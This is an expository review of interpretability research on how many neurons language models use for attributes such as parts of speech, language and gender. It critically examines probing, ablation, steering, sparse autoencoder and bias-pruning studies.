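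In every model, the two sentence-level tasks need more neurons than the two word-level ones. The number of labels could explain this for CCG tagging, which has hundreds, but not for finding phrases, which has fewer than part-of-speech tagging. In all the models except BERT, the top neurons for word-level tasks are mostly in the lower layers, and those for CCG tagging are mostly in the higher ones.

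Some labels within a task need far fewer neurons than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the translation system's neurons made up a quarter of each label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, the full stop fewer than ten, and the months of the year a couple. Small, fixed classes may need few neurons simply because a probe can recognise their members one by one.

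A probe needs even fewer neurons for a single attribute in one layer of BERT. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues studied grammatical attributes such as tense and number in 36 languages. On average, 35 of the 768 neurons captured a reasonable amount of the available information, and more neurons added little. Two neurons were enough to largely separate the past and present tenses in English. These counts are compatible with the 400 neurons for parts of speech, because tense has only a few values and "a reasonable amount" is a looser standard than half a point.

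Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured information in bits rather than relying on accuracy. For Latin, their probe averaged just over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would have scored 65%, and the measured information was close to zero. Accuracy can mislead in the same way when a probe targets a spurious attribute that most examples share.

### How redundant are the neurons?

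If 400 neurons match 9,984, the rest may be duplicates, irrelevant, or both. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, looked for duplicates without using task labels. They measured the correlation between every pair of neurons over about 44,000 words and defined the distance between two neurons as

distance = 1 − |correlation|

They then grouped nearby neurons into clusters and kept one random neuron from each. This let them discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with no loss of average accuracy on their tasks.

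However, the discarded neurons were not all duplicates. This result came from a distance limit of 0.7, which allows a typical correlation of only 0.3 between neurons in a cluster, or 9% shared variance. The test also left about 1,500 neurons in BERT, as many as the hardest task in the earlier table needed, so 1,500 random neurons might have worked as well.

With a stricter limit of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent layers. This is partly because each transformer layer adds its output to the running vector, so a coordinate often changes little from one layer to the next, and pooling 13 layers counts it 13 times.

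With task labels, Dalvi and colleagues could shrink the set further, and for several tasks fewer than 100 neurons kept over 97% of the original performance. But for sentence-level tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, they first trained the whole model on the task, which may itself have concentrated the relevant information in fewer neurons. Redundancy between layers depended on the task. Up to 11 of BERT's layers each came within 1% of the whole network's performance on grammatical tasks, but no single layer did so on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

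### From one neuron to eight

Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons inside the layers rather than coordinates of the running vector. They used seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. They tested over 100 attributes, such as the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupations of people named in the text.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds):

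F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the average scores on held-out text, using the best layer for each attribute and model:

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Weights of an L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
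| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 |

The best single neuron scores 0.83, and seven more add less than 0.09. As in the example with three neurons, ranking by probe weights does worse than ranking by differences in means for one neuron but better for larger sets. The differences in score between methods are small, though, and ranking by means took 0.3 seconds per probe, compared with 53 seconds for the search. The search also considered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in means and often ran out of time.

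Random neurons score surprisingly well, partly because guessing alone can give an F1 above zero. If a share p of the examples have the attribute, a probe that always answers "yes" scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is one half. Another reason is that Gurnee and colleagues chose the best layer by its score on the held-out text, which favours lucky results.

### When does one neuron suffice?

Single neurons did best on attributes of a whole passage, such as its language. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model was active almost only on French text. Another, in the billion-parameter model, responded to the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such attributes are important enough for each to have its own neuron.

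A high score doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations over all the text. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in running text that they barely affect a score based on randomly chosen words.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that responded to a two-word phrase, such as "social security", but not to either word in other phrases. They found many, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because the neurons respond to different sets of phrases and "social security" is the only phrase in all three sets. The phrases also never interfere by occurring together, since only one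 two-word phrase can end at any given word. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

A probe may need several neurons even without superposition, because an attribute can be a combination of others. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for separate sports rather than a general "athlete" neuron, so a probe for athletes would have to combine them. The apparent ice-hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada, which is a spurious attribute for identifying hockey players.

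Some attributes need many more neurons. Probes trained to detect false statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even these probes detected surprising wording rather than falsehood.

### Do larger models use fewer neurons per attribute?

Gurnee and colleagues found that, on average, a small set of neurons captured more of an attribute in larger models. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Results for parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little with model size, and small models needed fewer neurons than large ones for some simple properties of the text.

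They propose two opposing processes as models grow. Larger models learn rarer attributes, some of which get their own neurons. But they can also split a broad attribute into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting.

The number of neurons alone may explain part of the average trend. The largest model has over 40 times as many neurons as the smallest, so its best neurons would probably fit an attribute more closely even if its typical neuron were no more specialised.

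Individual neurons also matter less in larger models. Setting one French neuron to zero raised prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest. One neuron may therefore be enough for a probe to recognise French while the model itself relies on many others.

### Good probes and poor rankings

Until 2021, researchers usually judged a ranking by the accuracy of the same probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They tested three rankings (by probe weights, by greedy selection with a Gaussian probe and by difference in means) on a multilingual version of BERT. They combined each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, and also tried random and reversed rankings. They examined 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

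In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat random order and random order beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. In one group, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own ranking. In another group, the opposite happened because the Gaussian probe modelled the activations badly.

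The Gaussian probe's high accuracy came partly from memorising words. A standard check is a control task in which every word gets a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. Durrani and colleagues had used this task on their linear probes. A probe using all of BERT's neurons got about 82% of the random labels right, and one using the top 400 neurons for parts of speech got 64%. Using fewer neurons therefore reduces memorising but doesn't eliminate it.

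Antverg and Belinkov compared neuron rankings using the same linear probe. Greedy selection gave the best small sets of neurons, and probe weights gave the best large ones. Ranking by the difference in means usually came last.

### Does the model use the top-ranked neurons?

Their second objection was that a neuron may carry information that the model doesn't use. To test this, they set the top-ranked neurons to zero and checked whether the model still predicted the right word. Zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually had no effect. However, this test is easy to pass because the word to be predicted was in the model's input.

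Antverg and Belinkov then shifted activations instead of deleting them. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, they changed each selected neuron by

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for past − mean for present)

where α falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron towards 0 for the lowest. They counted how often the model then produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" for "makes". For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting the 50 neurons in layer 2 with the largest differences in means did this in 37% of cases. Setting the same 50 to zero never did.

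The table gives results for layer 12, with the number of neurons at which the effect levelled off:

| Attribute | Ranked by probe weights | Ranked by greedy selection | Ranked by difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Ranking by difference in means did worst with probes but usually does best in this test. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons that the model uses. But the test favours this ranking, because it moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its means, so the neurons ranked highest move furthest. The shifts are also extreme, since the top neuron moves eight times the normal distance between the two tenses. A fairer comparison would make the total change equal for every ranking.

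Later studies have addressed both objections. Gurnee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on every selection of neurons, so differences in score reflect the selection. When they set a neuron to zero, they checked the loss on other kinds of text as well as on the target. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use a similar idea as their main score, which is

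accuracy drop on the target class − average accuracy drop on the other classes

They also report how much each intervention harms the model's general ability to predict text. A ranking that only identifies neurons important for everything would do badly on both measures.

### Neurons that respond to word forms

Word recognition also affects estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measures how much of the overlap between two sets of active neurons comes from a shared word and how much from a shared meaning. It compares neuron activations for four kinds of sentence pair:

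| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

The lexical contribution ratio is then

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (same word and meaning − neither)

where each term is the average similarity of the activations. A positive R means that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning. R was positive in all nine models, which have up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, and R was 0.45. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers, so later layers depend less on word form.

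Correcting for word form seems to have a modest effect on counts of polysemantic neurons. It changed the classification of about 6% to 10% of GPT-2's flagged neurons. The paper calls this a conservative estimate because the correction covers only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word.

The study also finds that fewer than 1% of neurons are "sense-selective", meaning that their average activations for two meanings of a word differ by more than two standard deviations. For the words with the least data, chance alone could explain this result. With five sentences per meaning, the study's minimum, a neuron with normally distributed activations unrelated to the meaning would pass that cut-off about 1.3% of the time.

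Ablation gives mixed evidence for the role of these neurons. Fixing the neurons for one meaning at their average activation raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Fixing the neurons for the other meaning raised it by 0.55. But fixing the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64, so only the 2.62 rise is clearly larger than the noise.

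### Neurons compared with learned features

Since 2023, many researchers have turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. If each feature corresponded to one concept, a probe might need far fewer features than neurons.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They scored each neuron or feature by how much its activations differ between classes of text, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. For parts of speech, the average score was 0.34 for the model's neurons, 0.54 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and 0.60 for one with 65,000. For 14 categories of encyclopedia article, the averages were 0.41, 0.62, and 0.68.

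Two of the study's choices favour the autoencoders. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the running vector, so there was little reason to expect them to match concepts. Also, any feature that is active for only one class gets the top score of 1, so a feature that is almost never active can get that score without being much use to a probe.

When Fereidouni and colleagues removed a class from the model's predictions, whether learned features worked better than neurons depended on the method. Two methods that selectively weaken activations worked better on features, one in 38 of 40 comparisons and the other in all 40. Features had no advantage under the simplest kind of ablation, setting the selected units entirely to zero, where they did better in only 19 of 40.

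Autoencoder features can also respond to a word's form rather than its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* finds that 18% to 36% of the active features respond similarly to both meanings of a word, and a GPT-2 autoencoder with four times as many features did no better. One feature responded this way to 232 different words and was active on almost half of all inputs, although its automatic label described only adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale.

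Autoencoders may not need to learn much to score well. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A comparison of sparse probes on neurons and on autoencoder features therefore needs a near-random autoencoder as a control.

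## How widely are gender and other demographic words spread across neurons?

Research on gender in language models has mostly measured how few neurons an experimenter needs to change to make a model switch between "he" and "she", whereas probing studies measure how few neurons a probe needs to read. The results range from about three units in a small recurrent network to about 400 in GPT-2. These figures don't show how many units carry gender, because changing a few units can override what many others carry.

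### Swapping a neuron's activation

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrows a method that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug can affect a patient's health directly, but it can also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effects. In a language model, the word in the sentence corresponds to the drug and a neuron to the aspirin.

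One of their examples works as follows:

1. GPT-2 reads "The nurse said that" and predicts the next word. It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
2. The experimenters replace "nurse" with "man". The ratio rises to 31.5%/2.4%, or 13.1, which is about 94 times as high.
3. They go back to "nurse", but set one neuron to the activation it had for "man", and measure the ratio again.

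The neuron's indirect effect is

indirect effect = ratio after the swap / original ratio − 1

If the swap raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.5. Unlike zero ablation, this method gives the neuron a value it takes on a real sentence.

Vig and colleagues used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. For stereotypically male professions, they swapped in activations from "woman" and measured the ratio of "she" to "he". They treated each coordinate of the vector passed between layers, at the position of the profession word, as a neuron. GPT-2 small has 9,984 of these neurons, with 768 in each of its 12 layers and 768 in the embedding, the vector that represents a word before the first layer.

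They ranked the neurons by their individual effects and swapped them in sets of 96. Swapping the top 4%, or about 400 neurons, had as much effect as swapping all of them, and 57% of that top 4% were in the embedding and the first layer.

This result is less sparse than it sounds. Swapping only the 768 embedding coordinates turns "nurse" into "man" before the first layer, so the model processes the rest of the sentence as if the word had been "man". Those 768 are about 7.7% of the coordinates, so 7.7% would be enough even if gender were spread evenly over all of them. The 4% that Vig and colleagues found is about half of that. Some of that 4% may also carry occupation rather than gender, because "man" doesn't name a profession.

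Vig and colleagues also compared the joint effect of all the neurons in GPT-2 small, 112.3, with the sum of their separate effects, 4.0, and concluded that neurons work together to amplify one another. However, most of this gap could arise without any interaction between neurons, because effects on a ratio multiply. If 400 neurons each raised the ratio by 1.2%, independently of one another, their separate effects would add up to 4.8, while their joint effect would be 1.012⁴⁰⁰ − 1, or about 117. In the three larger versions of GPT-2, the sums are smaller, from 2.1 to 3.5, and the joint effects are about as large or larger, so multiplication alone explains less of the gap.

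### Learning which units to overwrite

Ranking neurons by their separate effects may not find the smallest set that can change a prediction. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, instead trained a mask that selects the units and the values to give them. They studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with two layers of 650 units. The intervention changes unit i as follows:

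new hᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)hᵢ + mᵢbᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the intervention overwrites the unit and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the replacement value. Training searches for the mask and values that best reverse the model's preference between two words. It penalises the number of overwritten units and, in most experiments, changes to the model's other predictions. Because gradient descent can't train a mask of zeros and ones directly, De Cao and colleagues let the mask take values between 0 and 1 during training and round them afterwards.

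For gender, they used sentences of the form "The [profession] [verb] because", followed by "he" or "she". For grammatical number, they made the model switch between singular and plural verbs. They overwrote the units either only at the subject of the sentence or at every word before the prediction.

| Attribute | Where the units are overwritten | Average number of units, out of 1,300 | Preferences reversed |
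|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Subject only | 5.7 | 95.8% |
| Gender | Every word | 3.3 | 100% |
| Number | Subject only | 5.0 | 88.8% |
| Number | Every word | 3.3 | 99.3% |

These counts are far lower than the 400 for GPT-2, but the test is also easier. Reversing the preference in the nurse example would take about a sevenfold rise in the ratio, while matching the full effect of "man" takes a 94-fold rise. The replacement values can also be extreme. LSTM activations lie between −1 and 1, and most of the values learned for overwriting gender at the subject are at one of those limits. Setting a few units to extreme values can outweigh information in many others, much as changing one final-layer weight can cancel 99 background units.

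De Cao and colleagues suspect that the network stores gender and number in other units, and that the ones they found only start the process. They also conclude that these units have no other discernible role, because penalizing changes to other predictions made little difference to the results. However, the penalty seems to cover only other words in the same short sentences, so it would miss most other roles.

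The selected units also vary between runs on the same network. In ten runs that overwrote gender at the subject, three units appeared every time and seven others appeared in 10% to 60% of runs. When De Cao and colleagues overwrote gender at every word, the runs selected six units in total, only one of which was among the earlier ten. More than one small set of units can therefore control the pronoun.

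Even a unit that appears in every run may not distinguish the two genders. Unit 288 gets an average value of −1.00 when the aim is "he" and −0.89 when the aim is "she". Values this similar can do little to steer the network toward a particular pronoun, so the unit probably helps in another way, such as by weakening the network's original prediction.

### Removing gender neurons from an occupation classifier

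*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tests whether removing gender neurons would make a biased classifier more accurate, which pronoun experiments don't show. Using biographies from Bias in Bios, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

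They used the balanced data and its gender labels to select the 55 neurons that most affected how well the classifier's output matched gender. They then fixed each one at its mean activation.

For comparison, they removed features learned by sparse autoencoders. They identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data. After inspecting the text that most activated each feature and the words it affected, they judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task and set them to zero. This method, called SHIFT, uses no gender labels.

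| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
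| Same features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

In the second column, "professor" counts as a match for men and "nurse" as a match for women, so a classifier that ignores gender scores 50%. The third and fourth columns are not in the paper but follow from the first two because the four groups are the same size.

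Removing the 55 neurons more than doubled accuracy on female professors and male nurses. It barely affected the other two groups, so the neurons can't have been essential for recognising professions. But removing them closed only a quarter of the gap in worst-group accuracy between the unmodified classifier and one trained on balanced data. The output still matched gender 73.2% of the time, which means much of the gender information the classifier used must have come from other neurons.

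The experiment does not show how many neurons would have been enough. The researchers removed 55 neurons to match the number of features, but there is no reason to expect gender to occupy the same number of neurons as features. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, they had to remove hundreds of neurons to match the effect of removing learned features. Measuring accuracy after removing 100, 200 and 500 neurons would better show how widely gender is spread. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the researchers fixed neurons at their means but set features to zero.

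They also used gender labels to help choose 55 features, and the resulting classifier's predictions matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.3%. The paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 62.9%, but that must be wrong if the other two figures are right, because with four groups of equal size, no group's accuracy could be below 68.4%.

The researchers abandoned the version of the experiment in which people would choose neurons instead of features, because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. The classifier trained on balanced data did best on the worst group with nothing removed, so the activations already contained enough information about profession. As with Waterbirds, much of the problem was how the classifier weighted its inputs.

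### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

A person's gender is usually irrelevant to whether they are a nurse, but the mention of a religion or an ethnic group can be part of what makes a comment toxic. This makes the units that carry such mentions harder to remove than the units that carry gender.

Suppose a classifier has one unit for hostile language and another for mentions of a group, each either 0 or 1. It calls a comment toxic when the following score is positive:

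score = hostile + 2 × group − 1.5

In this made-up example, only hostility towards a group counts as toxic.

| Comment | Original score | Score with the group unit at zero | Score with the group weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the weather | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Complaint about the weather | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Praise for Muslim neighbours | 0.5 (wrong) | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Attack on Muslims | 1.5 | −0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 |

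The original classifier relies too much on the group unit and labels the praise for Muslim neighbours toxic. Setting the unit to zero corrects that mistake, but the classifier then fails to flag the attack because it can no longer tell the attack from a complaint about the weather. Halving the unit's weight makes the classifier label all four comments correctly. The mention of a group is partly a spurious attribute and partly a core one here, so the classifier still needs the unit.

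The first kind of mistake is common in real classifiers. For instance, the CivilComments classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* flagged more than half of the non-toxic comments that mention Black identity. A pruning experiment would need to show that this rate falls while the classifier still detects attacks on the same group. As on Waterbirds, overall accuracy could stay high even if the classifier failed on either measure. None of the experiments on gender and bias described here counts the identity units in a toxicity classifier or measures both kinds of error after removing them.

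Gender can also be part of a word's definition. Vig and colleagues left professions such as "actress", "nun" and "monk" out of their measurements of total effects, because a model that predicts "she" after "actress" is using the word's meaning rather than a stereotype. The neurons for gender stereotypes could well overlap with those for gender in definitions. If they do, removing them would also make the model worse at ordinary grammar.

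### Pruning neurons without naming an attribute

Some pruning methods aim to remove spurious attributes without identifying any. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, rank neurons by how much they contribute to a model's preferred answer. They use integrated gradients, a method that adds up a neuron's influence as its strength rises from zero to its normal level:

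contribution = w ∫₀¹ M′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal weight, M is the highest score the model gives to any next word, and M′ is the rate at which M changes with the weight. If only one neuron's weight varies, the integral equals M at the normal weight minus M at zero, so the ranking is the same as ranking neurons by how far the top score falls when each is zeroed.

The ranking does not depend on whether the preferred answer is correct. Ali and colleagues try each layer in turn, pruning its top-ranked 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of neurons, and keep the combination of layer and percentage that gives the highest accuracy on ten example questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so this method prunes between about 700 and 5,700 neurons in one layer.

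Accuracy improved on all six benchmarks tested with this model. For example, it rose from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 88.9% to 92.1% on judging whether film reviews are positive. Pruning random neurons made almost no difference.

Ali and colleagues attribute the gains from pruning to removing "domain-specific mechanisms", such as associations between keywords and answers. But they report only accuracy on whole benchmarks and don't measure gender or any other named attribute, so these results don't show what the pruned neurons represent. On yes-or-no questions, pruning could also help by correcting a general tendency to answer "yes". A test that includes examples where a known keyword appears without its usual answer could distinguish these explanations.

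The random control is also weak. In 12 of 18 comparisons across three models, random pruning left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places. Pruning random neurons evidently disturbed the models very little, whereas the method deliberately selects neurons with large effects. A fairer control would disturb the models by the same amount, as Kousar and Zia's shuffled changes did. Ali and colleagues select the layer and percentage from 256 combinations in Llama 3.1 8B using only ten questions, so that choice is uncertain too.

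### Gender neurons in larger language models

You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) made the most detailed recent measurement for gender in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*. They looked for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, by comparing each neuron's activations on sentences in one category with its activations on sentences in the other two.

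To count as a gender neuron, a neuron had to meet three conditions:

- Its mean activation had to be at least half a standard deviation higher for one gender than for the others.
- Its odds of being active had to be about twice as high for that gender.
- It had to be active at least 8% of the time for that gender.

These cut-offs exclude neurons that carry gender weakly, however many there are. But the first condition isn't very strict for a single neuron. If activations are normally distributed and the two classes are equally common, a neuron that just meets it would identify the class correctly only 60% of the time.

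Zhiwen You and colleagues report that gender neurons typically make up less than 0.5% of a model's neurons, which in Llama 3.1 8B would be at most about 2,300 of 458,752. They show the exact counts only in a chart, but they also give the share of gender neurons in each group of layers, which allows an estimate in one case. For Llama 3.1 8B on GCGender, the smaller of their two sets of sentences, the shares are 41.1%, 5.5%, 11.0% and 42.5%. The smallest total that produces these percentages is 73 neurons (30, 4, 8 and 31), or 0.016% of the model's neurons, for all three genders together.

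The number and location of gender neurons depend heavily on the sentences used and the method of ranking neurons. The same model had many more gender neurons on InclusiveGender, the larger set of sentences, than on GCGender, and the share in its last six layers was 12.8% rather than 42.5%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first six layers contained 78.4% of the gender neurons on one set and 90.8% on the other. With another method, which looks for neurons active mainly for one gender, the share in those layers was only 32% to 38%.

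### What happens when the gender neurons are masked?

Zhiwen You and colleagues also disabled the neurons for two genders, asked each model to rewrite sentences in the third, and counted words such as "she", "he" and "they" in the output. On InclusiveGender, disabling the masculine and neutral neurons raised the share of feminine words by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B, or about one extra feminine word in 600, and by 0.89 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

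On GCGender, the same test raised the feminine share in Qwen2.5 7B by 0.07 points. When the researchers varied the three cut-offs one at a time on this set, the change ranged from a fall of 0.22 points to a rise of 0.08. These changes are too small and unstable to establish that the selected neurons control gender.

Human judgements were more favourable. Two annotators found that 85% and 87% of the normal rewrites expressed the intended gender, compared with 99% and 94% after masking. But these tests had no control that masked the same number of random neurons. The prompt also named the intended gender, so the model could express it without relying on the selected neurons.

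Removing even fewer neurons seems to change a model's bias very little. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) ranks neurons in a model's final layers by how strongly their activations change when a demographic attribute in the prompt changes. Zeroing the top-ranked neuron changed bias scores on BBQ, a question-answering test for stereotypes, by 0.12 percentage points on questions with too little information to answer and by 0.07 points on the rest. Five of nine longer responses were identical to the original model's. The largest intervention zeroed 40 neurons, or 0.031% of the total.

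The paper concludes that the neurons regulate bias within a redundant system instead of storing stereotypes, and that the rest of the circuit compensates when one is removed. But the model's output would also stay the same if that neuron had little effect on it, or if it were one of hundreds that each carry a small part of the attribute. Showing compensation would require measuring whether other neurons have a larger effect after the first is removed, as Gong and colleagues did with backup attention heads. The ranking also ignores whether a neuron strengthens or weakens a stereotype, so the effects of removing several at once could cancel out.

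### Do names, pronouns and job titles use the same neurons?

A biography can reveal gender through a first name, a pronoun, a job title or the name of a women's college. If different neurons respond to each of these, a classifier will still have the other clues after the pronoun neurons are removed. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from biographies and found that the remaining text still contained clues to gender.

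Some evidence suggests that models handle these clues differently. When Vig and colleagues replaced a profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 medium was spread much more evenly over the layers than the effect for "he" and "she". For sentences that require working out who a pronoun refers to, they examined attention heads instead of neurons. Swapping 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of swapping all of them. The first six of those 10 were in the middle layers, whereas the neurons with the largest effects for professions were mostly at the start of the network.

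The neurons that control bias also seem to vary with the context of the prompt. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination*, define a "bias neuron" as one that significantly affects biased outputs, and propose a way to find and remove such neurons automatically. But *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) finds no universal bias neuron. Pruning neurons chosen for one kind of prompt brought the average difference between groups close to zero for that kind of prompt, while more general pruning removed only part of the difference.

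A ranking can also depend on the probe used to produce it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes a search that trains a probe with two hidden layers on a model's activations. It then estimates how much each attention head, and each neuron within the most influential heads, contributes to the probe's predictions. Such a probe can combine clues in ways that the model doesn't, so the researchers also zero the selected neurons in the model itself. They score the result by

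iCAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50

where SS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, and LMS is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. A model with an SS of 60 and an LMS of 90 scores 72. If pruning brought SS to 50 but reduced LMS to 70, the score would fall to 70, so the measure penalises pruning that removes stereotypes by damaging the model's language.

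The best way to find out whether names, pronouns and job titles share neurons would be to rank the neurons separately for each in the same model, then test whether removing the neurons for one affects the others. The InclusiveGender sentences are poorly suited to this because each pairs a gendered or neutral term, usually a job title, with a matching pronoun, and none contains a name. A neuron that responds only to "she" would therefore look the same as one that responds to every sign that a person is a woman.
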